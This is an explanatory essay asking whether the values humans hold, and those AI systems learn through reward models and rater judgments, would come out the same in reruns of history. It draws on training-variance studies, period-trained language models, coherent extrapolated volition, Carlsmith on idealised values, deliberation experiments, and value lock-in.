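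Forethought adds that it is no surprise if history looks like progress to us, because past values changed into ours and we judge the past by ours. People in almost any history could look back and see progress towards their own views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then offer three explanations that don't involve moral truth. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that depended on chance, and if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War, other values might have spread instead. Or industrial societies may favour liberal values, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically. Or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely. Pressure can change sincere belief as well as behaviour. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most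 Mormons now disapprove of it.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation of the trend | What we should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| One contingent wave | Ties to the societies where the wave began predict a country's values better than its wealth does |
| Needs of industrial society | Countries grow more liberal as they industrialise, whatever their traditions, and the trend fades if the economic advantage disappears |
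| Pressure to conform | Official positions change before private opinions, and countries that can ignore the pressure change least |
| Growing moral knowledge | Values follow better information and open debate, even where change brings no economic or diplomatic reward |

Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart found that people's material security, education and access to information predict a society's support for emancipative values much better than its religious tradition or region does, according to the Blog of the APA. This counts against the simplest version of the single-wave explanation and fits the industrial explanation well. It isn't conclusive, because countries often became rich through contact with the West, and their schools may teach Western ideas. Wealth and education could then partly measure how far the wave had reached. The contrast between Canada and Hong Kong is also hard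 to explain by wealth alone.

The same evidence fits the idea that moral knowledge grows. Smyth has argued that education and access to information help people discover truths in science and mathematics, and that it would be odd if ignorance and isolation were better for discovering moral ones. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need cases where people have either wealth or good information, but not both. If a country grew rich from oil while its government censored debate, the industrial explanation would predict more liberal values, and Smyth's view would predict much less change. The opposite case would be a poor country with good schools and a free press.

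Forethought points out that much past progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. If moral knowledge were driving the trend, we would expect some comparable progress for victims who can't do any of this, such as farmed animals. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. A defender of Huemer could reply that concern for animals is at an earlier stage, as concern for enslaved people once was. But people are eating far more meat than they used to, which makes that reply less convincing.

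## Would AI systems trained again on human judgments learn the same values?

An AI system that learns from people will pick up their accidental values along with the others, whether or not those values deserve less trust. Unlike historians, developers can run the process again. They can retrain a system on the same data, recruit new people to judge its answers, combine the same judgments differently, or replace modern text with old text. If the results differ, the cause could be measurement noise, luck in training, disagreement among people alive now, or history, and these causes are easy to confuse.

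### How judgments become scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, so it learns the values and attitudes in that writing along with the grammar. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of good answers. Next, paid raters typically compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also write a list of principles, called a constitution, and have a language model compare answers by those principles. Klingefjord and colleagues note that human comparisons usually come from a small group of contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller group of employees.

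If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, a standard reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), which is 73 percent for a 1-point lead. But nobody can tell from the scores alone whether raters disagree with each other or each rater's answers are noisy. The lead would be 1 point if 73 percent of raters firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B, or if every rater found the choice hard and picked A 73 percent of the time.

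The method also assumes that preferences record values well enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. But the assumption is very common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They also found researchers replacing human raters with AI judges. New judgments may then come from a model that learned from the old ones.

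### The same data again

The smallest change between training runs is a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies of a small language model that differed only in their seeds. It measured how often each copy assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that went against the stereotype. The overall scores barely varied, with standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points on one test and 0.8 on another, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points on one test.

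Some of that variation may be noise, because a few categories in these tests contain fewer than 100 pairs of sentences. If ten models chose at random in a category of 70 pairs, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 18 points. Tests of stereotyping are also a rough measure of a model's values. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on averages alone, since two training runs can have the same overall score but differ on a particular subject.

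In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values by using American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They built training sets in which a chosen share of the answers matched the Democratic majority. Of the trained model's answers that matched either party's majority, they then measured the share that matched the Democratic one. When they repeated the training with three seeds, the standard deviation of this share was typically 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the training method.

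Changing the format of the questions mattered far more. Liu and colleagues gave three ordinary chat models the same questions in five formats. When they reversed the order of the options, the models' choices differed from those in the other formats about half the time on average. A researcher who tested two models in one format each could easily mistake this noise for a difference in values.

Averaging over training runs reduces the effect of chance, as averaging over worlds did in Music Lab. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned three times on the same data with different random seeds, then tested for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but the average over seeds closely tracked the pattern in the fully fine-tuned model. But a developer usually releases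 only one model, so its users get the biases of that particular run.

### The same judgments, a different learner

Differences can be larger when developers keep the same human judgments but change the model that learns from them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models, including a pair that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the pair scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

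Christian and colleagues found the same contrast across ten leading reward models. Those built from Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships. They then trained their own pairs of models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Roughly 100,000 comparisons closed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but that wasn't enough for a third family, Qwen. Another group's pair still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although the training method may have preserved more of the original models.

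The starting model matters again when the language model learns from the reward model. In theory, this step multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends on their scores. Suppose the factor is 3. A model that gave answer A 20 percent of the time before this step will give it 43 percent of the time afterward, and a model that gave it 80 percent of the time will give it 92 percent of the time. Although the raters' judgments have the same effect on the odds in both cases, only the second model gives A most of the time.

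Other technical choices have similar effects. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions models took on topics such as immigration during training. Fine-tuning on example answers mostly set those positions, although the examples were meant to teach models to follow instructions. One popular set of examples made models more neutral, and another made them more supportive of whatever a question was about. Later training on standard preference data changed these positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in style.

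Bhatia and colleagues then built preference data in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as preferred, one algorithm, which includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, left a model's support unchanged. Another raised it by 15 points, and a third raised it much further. An engineer might choose between these algorithms for cost or stability without realising that the choice affects the model's politics.

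These experiments used small or medium-sized open models, so the numbers may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem, because Christian and colleagues found that the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew as the models got bigger.

Agreement between different companies' models would not be very reassuring either. Galton's problem applies to them too, because they learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's answers. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models whose political, religious or educational leanings differed by an average of 63 points, and had each one answer questions on subjects such as mathematics, none of which concerned opinions. Smaller models trained only on those answers differed in the same direction, though by only 1.5 to 5.6 points.

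### New raters from the same society

Liu and colleagues' experiment also suggests what would happen if developers recruited new raters. One fine-tuned model sided with Democrats 72 percent of the time when 60 percent of its training answers matched the Democratic majority, and 26 percent of the time when 40 percent did. A 20-point change in the training data therefore changed how often the model sided with Democrats by 46 points.

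Suppose a company randomly hires 50 raters from a population split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and each rater gives the typical answers of their party. The share of Democrats among the raters would have a standard deviation of 7 points across hiring rounds. If the model responds to that share as strongly as in the experiment, its score would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and about a third of reruns would produce a model whose answers match one party's at least 65 percent of the time. With 1,000 raters, the standard deviation of the score would be under 4 points.

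That estimate applies to the most divisive questions, since Liu and colleagues left out every question on which the two majorities agreed. They also found that the exaggeration mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. But hiring more raters reduces only the effect of chance in who gets picked. If a company always recruits through the same agency, new raters may reproduce the old result because the agency keeps finding the same kind of people.

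Some projects ask the public for principles instead of ratings. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project that Klingefjord and colleagues discuss, used an online platform where people submitted statements and voted on one another's. Statements with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". A second group would very likely approve the same statements, because vague principles leave the disputed questions to whoever interprets them. A group from a history in which slavery survived would very likely approve them too, but its members would mean something very different by "the right thing".

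Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific answers. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what mattered in a situation such as giving advice on abortion, and the participants then judged which of two values was wiser. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked at the top. They used only one sample, so their study can't show whether another 500 Americans would have produced the same ranking.

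A proper test would give the same task to several panels from the same population and keep them apart, as in a multiple-worlds experiment. Sampling alone would make small panels disagree. If 55 percent of the population supports a principle, a majority of a random panel of 41 people will oppose it 26 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for a panel of 501. Small panels can also miss people whose experience matters. If 2 percent of the population has been through the situation under discussion, 44 percent of 41-person panels will include none of them.

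Discussion could push panels further apart or bring them together. Members who speak first may act as early movers. But a panel that must give reasons for its recommendations may be less swayed by early movers, as the players in Macy and colleagues' prediction game seemed to be.

### The same votes, a different result

Even if every rater gave the same answers in a rerun, the outcome could depend on how the designers combined them. Suppose 80 percent of participants belong to one camp and 20 percent to another. Statement A has the support of 95 percent of the large camp and 10 percent of the small one, while statement B has 70 percent support in both. A wins a simple vote by 78 percent to 70, but B wins under bridging, the rule behind Collective Constitutional AI, because bridging favours statements with support across groups.

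The order of decisions can matter as well. Here three people consider three linked statements, and each person's answers are consistent:

| | Fish can suffer | If fish can suffer, farming them is wrong | Farming fish is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another, although each member's answers are consistent. The group might avoid this by voting on one statement at a time and sticking to what it has already decided. If it votes on the columns from left to right, it accepts the first two statements and must then conclude that farming fish is wrong. If it starts with the last column, it decides that farming fish is acceptable and must then reject whichever of the other two statements it reaches last. The group condemns fish farming in two of the six possible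 orders.

Majorities can contradict themselves like this fairly often. Under the usual logical reading of "if", there are four consistent ways to answer the three questions. If each person picks one of the four at random, the majority's answers will contradict each other in 9 percent of three-person groups and in about a quarter of very large ones. Real opinions aren't random, so the true frequency could be much higher or lower, but making the group larger doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

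A public that votes on an AI constitution one line at a time could run into this problem. It could agree in advance that votes on reasons always override votes on conclusions, or the reverse, but then the choice of rule would decide the fish question. People in a rerun of history could also hold exactly the same views and still end up with different laws if their courts ruled on moral questions in a different order.

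The order of training steps also matters. After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues applied two more training methods, DPO and GRPO, in both orders. DPO trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, while GRPO has the model produce several answers and reinforces the ones that score best. Of all the sequences in the study, models exaggerated the majority opinion in the data least when DPO came first, but they exaggerated it strongly when GRPO came first.

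Early training could also be hard to undo. Liu and colleagues took eleven versions of a model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, and trained them further. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced data brought all of them to roughly even, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix of opinions in the last stage could bring certain versions to even.

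Models with the same final score can also behave differently if their training histories differ. One group of models was neutral after the first stage of training and stayed neutral to the end. When Liu and colleagues instructed these models to switch to the other party's answer, the models switched on 58 percent of questions. Models that leaned Republican or Democratic after the first stage and later became neutral switched on only 5 to 7 percent. A developer who checked only the final score would miss this difference.

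### Training on another century

The reruns so far all use present-day people and mostly present-day text. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the period in *ProgressGym*, using 38 gigabytes of writing from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. They trained modern Llama 3 models further on each century's text, then on instructions chosen to avoid any particular period or moral view. This produced 18 models, two per century. The team measured the models' values with about 5,000 questions on moral dilemmas, values and worldviews.

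The models were meant to stand in for people of each century, so that researchers could test whether AI systems can follow or predict moral change. But a Llama model trained on some medieval text had already been trained on the modern internet, and it retains most of what it learned there. Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. A small difference between the models for 1300 and 1900 would therefore be very weak evidence that values hardly changed between those years.

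The texts themselves show clearer trends. Religious content peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and fell sharply after the seventeenth. But almost all the documents are in English, and one legal collection supplies more than two thirds of the text by length. Changes in what lawyers and printers produced could be mistaken for changes in what people cared about.

Newer models learn only from old text, which avoids a head start from modern text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English writing from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers also released a modern model with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Researchers who compare the two can largely rule out the design as the cause of any difference, but they can't rule out the random seed without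 training several copies of each.

Modern values may still get into the chat version of talkie. Its developers fine-tuned it on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias so that it would answer questions in the manner of the period. They then used an AI judge to train it to follow instructions better. If the judge was a modern model, talkie may have learned some of the judge's standards for a good answer.

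*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a study of moral judgment in which participants question talkie, then predict whether it will label various situations good, bad or neither, and why. The researchers chose 12 situations that made sense both in 1930 and today, collected one answer from the model for each, and scored participants' predictions against those answers. The scores can show how well people understand a model from another period, but not whether real people in 1930 would have agreed with its answers or whether the model would give the same answers again.

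Most tests of period models measure how well they fit old writing. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie's base version did best at judging which answers were likely in a historical text. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance because they assigned higher probability to modern wording than to authentic wording. This difference in style could easily distort a test of values. If a period model assigns higher probability to "It is a sin" than to "It's harmful", it may have learned only how people phrased their disapproval, not what they disapproved of.

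*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports how much worse several models predict text written after their training data ends. Later text takes 41 percent more bits to encode for talkie's base version, whose data stops at 1930, and 42 percent more for a version of Llama 3.1 whose data stops at 2023. Culture has surely changed more since 1930 than since 2023, so we can't use this measure to judge how far a society's values have moved.

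Even a perfect model of old writing would leave out most people. Far more writing survives from slaveholders in eighteenth-century Barbados than from the people they enslaved, so a model trained on it would learn mainly what slaveholders wrote.

Period models are also trained on text from our own history, only earlier text. If talkie and its modern twin give different answers about divorce, published attitudes to divorce probably changed between 1930 and now, but they could have changed the same way in every rerun of history. To learn about contingency from text, researchers would need models trained on text from societies that started alike and then developed separately, and such societies are hard to find.

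### Reliable results from one history

Suppose developers had trained an AI system on the answers from only one of Macy and colleagues' political worlds. Retraining it with new random seeds would have changed little. New raters from the same world would have confirmed the result, because they could see which party favoured each statement. After repeating both checks many times, the developers could have concluded that they had found stable differences between the parties. In another world, the same checks would have supported the opposite conclusion about many of the statements just as strongly.

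Outside the laboratory, developers can collect judgments only from people shaped by the one history that happened. More careful training and larger panels will measure more accurately what those people think, which is useful. But a value that nearly everyone now shares, such as the rejection of slavery, will pass every test of repeatability, so these tests can't show whether it was almost inevitable or depended on one campaign in London.

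Richer data might help with part of this. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that in a model built on preferences, the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary shift in taste, because the model contains no reasons for either position. They propose recording how values support one another and why people hold them, though they acknowledge these methods are still mostly theoretical. Someone could then at least check whether a value rests on a false belief. But the reasons would come from the same history as the values, and people in a world that had kept slavery would also have reasons for accepting it.

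## Would reflection bring different histories to the same values?

Measuring people's values more carefully can't remove an accident that everyone in a society shares, but more thought might. An AI system could aim at what people would value after learning more and thinking for longer, instead of what they value now. If people in a history that kept slavery would reject it after enough reflection, and we would give up whatever errors our own history has left us with, it would matter much less which history the system learned from. But this works only if reflection brings different societies to the same values, rather than just making each society's values consistent.

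### What Yudkowsky proposed

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in another sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want Fred's volition. Under CEV, an AI would predict the volition of all humanity on much harder questions and act where people's volitions agree.

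Each clause of the definition adds a correction. "Knew more" fixes mistakes like Fred's. "Thought faster" adds conclusions that people would reach with more time or a better brain. "Were more the people we wished we were" leaves out desires that people would disown. For example, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve purely out of hatred but says he is protecting others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once his hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. "Had grown up farther together" requires the AI to predict how people would influence one another as well as what each would conclude alone. People's reflective views would also determine how the AI extrapolates and how it interprets the result.

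Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference among 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 percent.

Yudkowsky used three measures, which he called ad hoc, to judge how far to trust a prediction of what someone would want. Spread is high when the prediction could come out in several ways, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a prediction at a short distance, need a lot of education and argument before one at a medium distance seemed obvious, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

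### Forks ahead and forks behind

Yudkowsky expected that reflection might have more than one result. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want in the code of a safe one. Fred would need years of study before he could answer, and he would probably write different AIs in different branches of the future. The programmers' starting definition of volition could also matter. The AI would use it to work out a better one, and different starting definitions might lead to different end points, or all to essentially the same one. Yudkowsky noted that even a bird chirping in the programmers' window could have a huge effect on the fate of humanity, but he was fairly relaxed about there being several possible results, provided that people ended up in a good place to live.

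Where humanity's future views depend on decisions people haven't made yet, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open and wait. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should not guess, and the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". He accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent.

He also suggests that the AI should need much more agreement to do something than to prevent it, although later in the essay he doubts that this rule belongs in the starting design. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

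These precautions deal only with future forks for the people whose views the AI extrapolates. Suppose it predicts that nearly everyone alive today would still reject slavery after reflection, however the future goes. Spread would be low and agreement high, so the AI would act on that value. But an AI following the same procedure in a history that had kept slavery might predict just as confidently that most people would go on accepting it. Low spread shows that a value is stable from now on, but people from another history might still never reach it.

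### Whether the gap shrinks or widens

In a hypothetical example, two societies' values start 10 units apart on a scale, and both societies reflect on them in rounds.

| What each round of reflection does | Gap after 5 rounds | Gap after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the gap | 0.3 | Almost 0 |
| Widens the gap by a tenth | 16 | 1,174 |
| Moves each society halfway to its own endpoint, with the endpoints 6 units apart | 6.1 | 6.0 |
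| Moves each society 1 unit up or down at random | Typically about 10.5 | Typically about 14 |

The gap between the societies' values would halve with each round of reflection if they differed only because of mistakes and each round corrected half of the mistakes that remained. The gap would widen if people judged new arguments by the values they already had. A society that cared slightly more about authority would find appeals to authority slightly more persuasive, and would begin the next round caring about authority even more.

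In the third case, reflection removes errors, but the societies also differ in ways that aren't errors, such as how much they care about family compared with strangers. Both eventually stop changing, and each can truthfully say that its values have survived every criticism, yet more than half of the original gap remains. Real values don't lie on a single scale, so some could converge while others moved apart.

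### Why the gap might shrink

Many moral disagreements are really disagreements about facts. In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Others come from errors of reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to greatly reduce both kinds of error. A person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, each covering millions of years of thought.

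Slavery is a useful test of this hope. There is a reasonable case that CEV would have condemned slavery even if someone had carried it out in 1750, before there was any campaign against it. Brown thinks many people felt uneasy about slavery but did nothing. CEV should correct that kind of failing, because it is based on what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". CEV also counts everyone, so enslaved people would have mattered as much as their owners, and few wishes are stronger or clearer than the wish not to be a slave. But someone can wish not to be a slave without wanting slavery to end for everyone else, as the West African princes who went back to trading slaves showed.

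People also share much of their psychology. Yudkowsky suggested that goodwill adds up across people in a way that hatred does not. If Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, their wishes cancel out, but the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce one another. This might also help people with different histories reach the same values, because whom people hate depends heavily on their history, while goodwill towards everyone would be much the same wherever it arose. But Yudkowsky was not confident about this, and took seriously the possibility that only 20 percent of people would turn out to be kind on reflection, and that the other 80 percent would vote to exclude them.

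If there are moral facts and good reasoners tend to discover them, reflection would lead people who start with different values to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Better minds might settle questions that humans have argued about for millennia.

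Many people who don't believe in moral facts expect convergence anyway. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people think a near-best future would be fairly likely even if one person ruled the world.

### Why it might not

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that widespread convergence is unlikely. They point out that much of today's agreement is about means, such as health, which nearly everyone values because it helps with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology to pursue each aim directly, the first might want people to live in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a loss.

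This also weakens the survey evidence. If benevolence ranks high in most nations because groups need cooperation, as Schwartz and Bardi suggested, people might stop agreeing on its importance once machines did most of the work.

The second argument is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart will be only 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think of reflection as at least partly a random walk, so the fact that people's values are close today is weak evidence of where they would end up.

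But the comparison assumes flat ground. If the ground slopes towards a single valley, both walkers may end up there, and even a gentle slope limits how far they drift apart. For example, if each society took the random steps in the last row of the table but also moved a tenth of the way towards some common point in every round, the typical gap would settle at about 3 units, no matter how long the societies reflected.

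Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that human nature is enough to lead people to the same values on reflection. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. They would still need to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best (including some that no human has ever had), and what kinds of brain or other physical structure produce those experiences most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions free parameters, and see no reason why different people would settle them the same way if there are no moral facts to determine the answers.

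The method of reflection also leaves some choices open. People have to decide how much weight to give their intuitions compared with simple principles, which arguments should persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Two societies with the same intuitions and the same facts could make any of these choices differently and end up with different values.

This is a strong argument, but it sets a very high standard for convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future that all of them would consider nearly ideal, and they think small disagreements could remove most of its value. Suppose that after reflection two societies have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on any given moral question, independently of the others. They would agree on all of 20 questions only 12 percent of the time, and on all of 50 questions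 about 0.5 percent of the time. An AI system designing the whole future would need agreement on all of many such questions, but one that only has to know whether slavery is wrong needs agreement on a single question, which the argument gives much less reason to doubt.

People might also reject the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Someone may suspect that after countless years of thought they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present. Others might accept only reflection that leaves their religion or politics intact, much as politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that moral facts, if they exist, may be so alien that people would prefer not to learn them.

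This problem gets worse if convergence takes a lot of reflection. Two societies that reach the same values only after fifty rounds of reflection may both have moved so far from their original values that people in neither would recognise the result as their own. Yudkowsky calls this a long distance, and he would trust such results mainly as warnings.

### Which reflective self?

Such proposals rest on the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines this theory in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), was drawn to it because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if there are no independent moral facts. But he came to doubt that a person has only one idealised version.

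Theories of idealised reflection often require the idealised person to have full information. No human brain could contain it, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons he can't explain to the present Joe, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. The present Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

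The order in which people learn things may matter even if they eventually learn everything. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may consider it brainwashing before reading it but would consider it insight afterward. To decide whether proper reflection includes reading this book, the altruist already needs some of the values that reflection was supposed to produce.

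Asking people how they want to reflect doesn't solve the problem, because they may be torn, or give different answers depending on the weather or what they have just read. Asking their idealised selves is circular. Almost any process, including brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it. This is a particular problem when societies have different histories. If one society reflects by studying scripture and another by holding open debates, each may become more convinced that its own method was right.

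Carlsmith considers two replies, that many different methods might converge anyway and that some indeterminacy is tolerable. However much his plausible idealised selves disagree, none of them would want him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so they could still rule things out. This fits Yudkowsky's idea of listening more readily to "no" than to "yes". But in discussion with commenters on the essay, Carlsmith guessed that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started. He thinks people partly have to create their values by choosing, because no hypothetical self can do it for them.

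One commenter suggested replacing the leap to a galaxy-sized mind with "baby steps", in which people at each stage approve the next one. They might first imagine themselves free from catastrophe and destructive conflict, then let those safer selves decide how to continue. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable. It doesn't guarantee convergence, though, since two people could approve of every step they take and still end up with very different values. The commenter also acknowledged that early steps could change the balance of power between groups, or between one person's conflicting desires.

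Another commenter proposed treating the theory as an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until people understand morality better. Carlsmith once thought of it in much the same way, because even if moral facts exist, reflecting as well as possible is the only way people know to look for them. He has since become less comfortable with this view because he doubts that "just reflect" describes one well-defined procedure.

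### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have used computer models to test one method of reflection, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone might think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but may not push a man in front of it to save the five. The principle that nobody may kill one person to save five fits the second judgment but not the first. The person can give up the first judgment or look for another principle, and the two choices may lead to different equilibria.

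Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated the process with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments and two random starting points for each. Reflection increased agreement, roughly as in the third row of the table, but did not produce a unique result. However, both starting points in a pair had the same arguments and priorities, and faithfulness to initial judgments counted for only 10 percent of the score. Two real histories could differ in which arguments people knew and in how stubbornly they defended their first opinions, and either difference would probably reduce agreement.

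*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports more pessimistic results. Its simulated people come across cases one at a time. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Left to themselves, they tended to diverge. Shared intuitions, shared starting principles and similar ways of handling conflicts all limited the divergence, but even extensive support of this kind did not rule it out.

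In Freivogel's model, the simulated people have all the sentences and arguments available from the start, while in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's they discover new cases as they go. Human history is much more like the second model. An AI system that could weigh every known argument together might be closer to the first, which is some reason to hope it would depend less on the order in which people happened to think of things.

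### When people talk it over

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely because their members influence one another. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to predict such influence, as part of people growing up together. Experiments on group discussion give some idea of how this influence affects people's views, but nobody has tested anything close to the reflection that CEV describes.

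Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. Sunstein and colleagues report that discussion made erratic awards of money even more erratic. If discussion mainly corrected individual errors, juries should have been more predictable than single jurors. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

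The juries' awards were also systematically higher than the median juror had favoured before deliberation. The researchers think this is because arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. A bias like this could lead people with different histories to the same values by pushing them all in the same direction, but those would be the values that are easiest to argue for.

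In a smaller experiment, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) compared groups that started with different values. They recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. People within each group agreed more afterwards, while the division between the cities grew.

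That resembles the second row of the table, but the experiment had only one round, few people, and three political issues on which Americans already had firm party loyalties. In Macy and colleagues' prediction game, players who had to think of reasons were less swayed by the early movers, which hints at the opposite. Neither experiment gave people years to think or corrected their factual mistakes, and the case for convergence relies mostly on those conditions.

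A defender of CEV could also object that the Colorado groups were like-minded, whereas Yudkowsky wanted all of humanity to grow up together. Mixed groups might well have moved closer. This is a good objection for disagreements within our own history, where liberals and conservatives can talk to each other, but people from different reruns of history could never meet. Each society would reflect only with people who shared its past, like the citizens of Boulder, and its members might move further from other societies as they came to agree with one another.

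## Could AI make accidents of history permanent, and what can designers do?

Time might remove the accidents of history from people's values, even if better measurement and more reflection do not. Every country that once allowed slavery has since banned it, and people could eventually correct the errors they make now. But they can do so only if their values stay open to change, and AI could make those values much harder to change.

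In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome was once notably uncertain, but only a much smaller set of outcomes still has more than a trivial chance. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could at first have adopted many different values, but from some point on they all hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

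A lot can still change after lock-in. If one country came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but the long-run future could still depend on which country it was. The definition also doesn't imply that the locked-in values are bad, and most people would be glad to lock in the ban on slavery. The worry is that lock-in fixes whatever values powerful people happen to hold at the time, which in 1750 would probably have included acceptance of slavery.

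### Why old values faded and new ones might not

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers the objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually disappear. History seems to support it. Suppose a society has a 10 percent chance each century of abandoning a value it inherited. The chance that it has kept the value is 35 percent after 1,000 years and 0.5 percent after 5,000.

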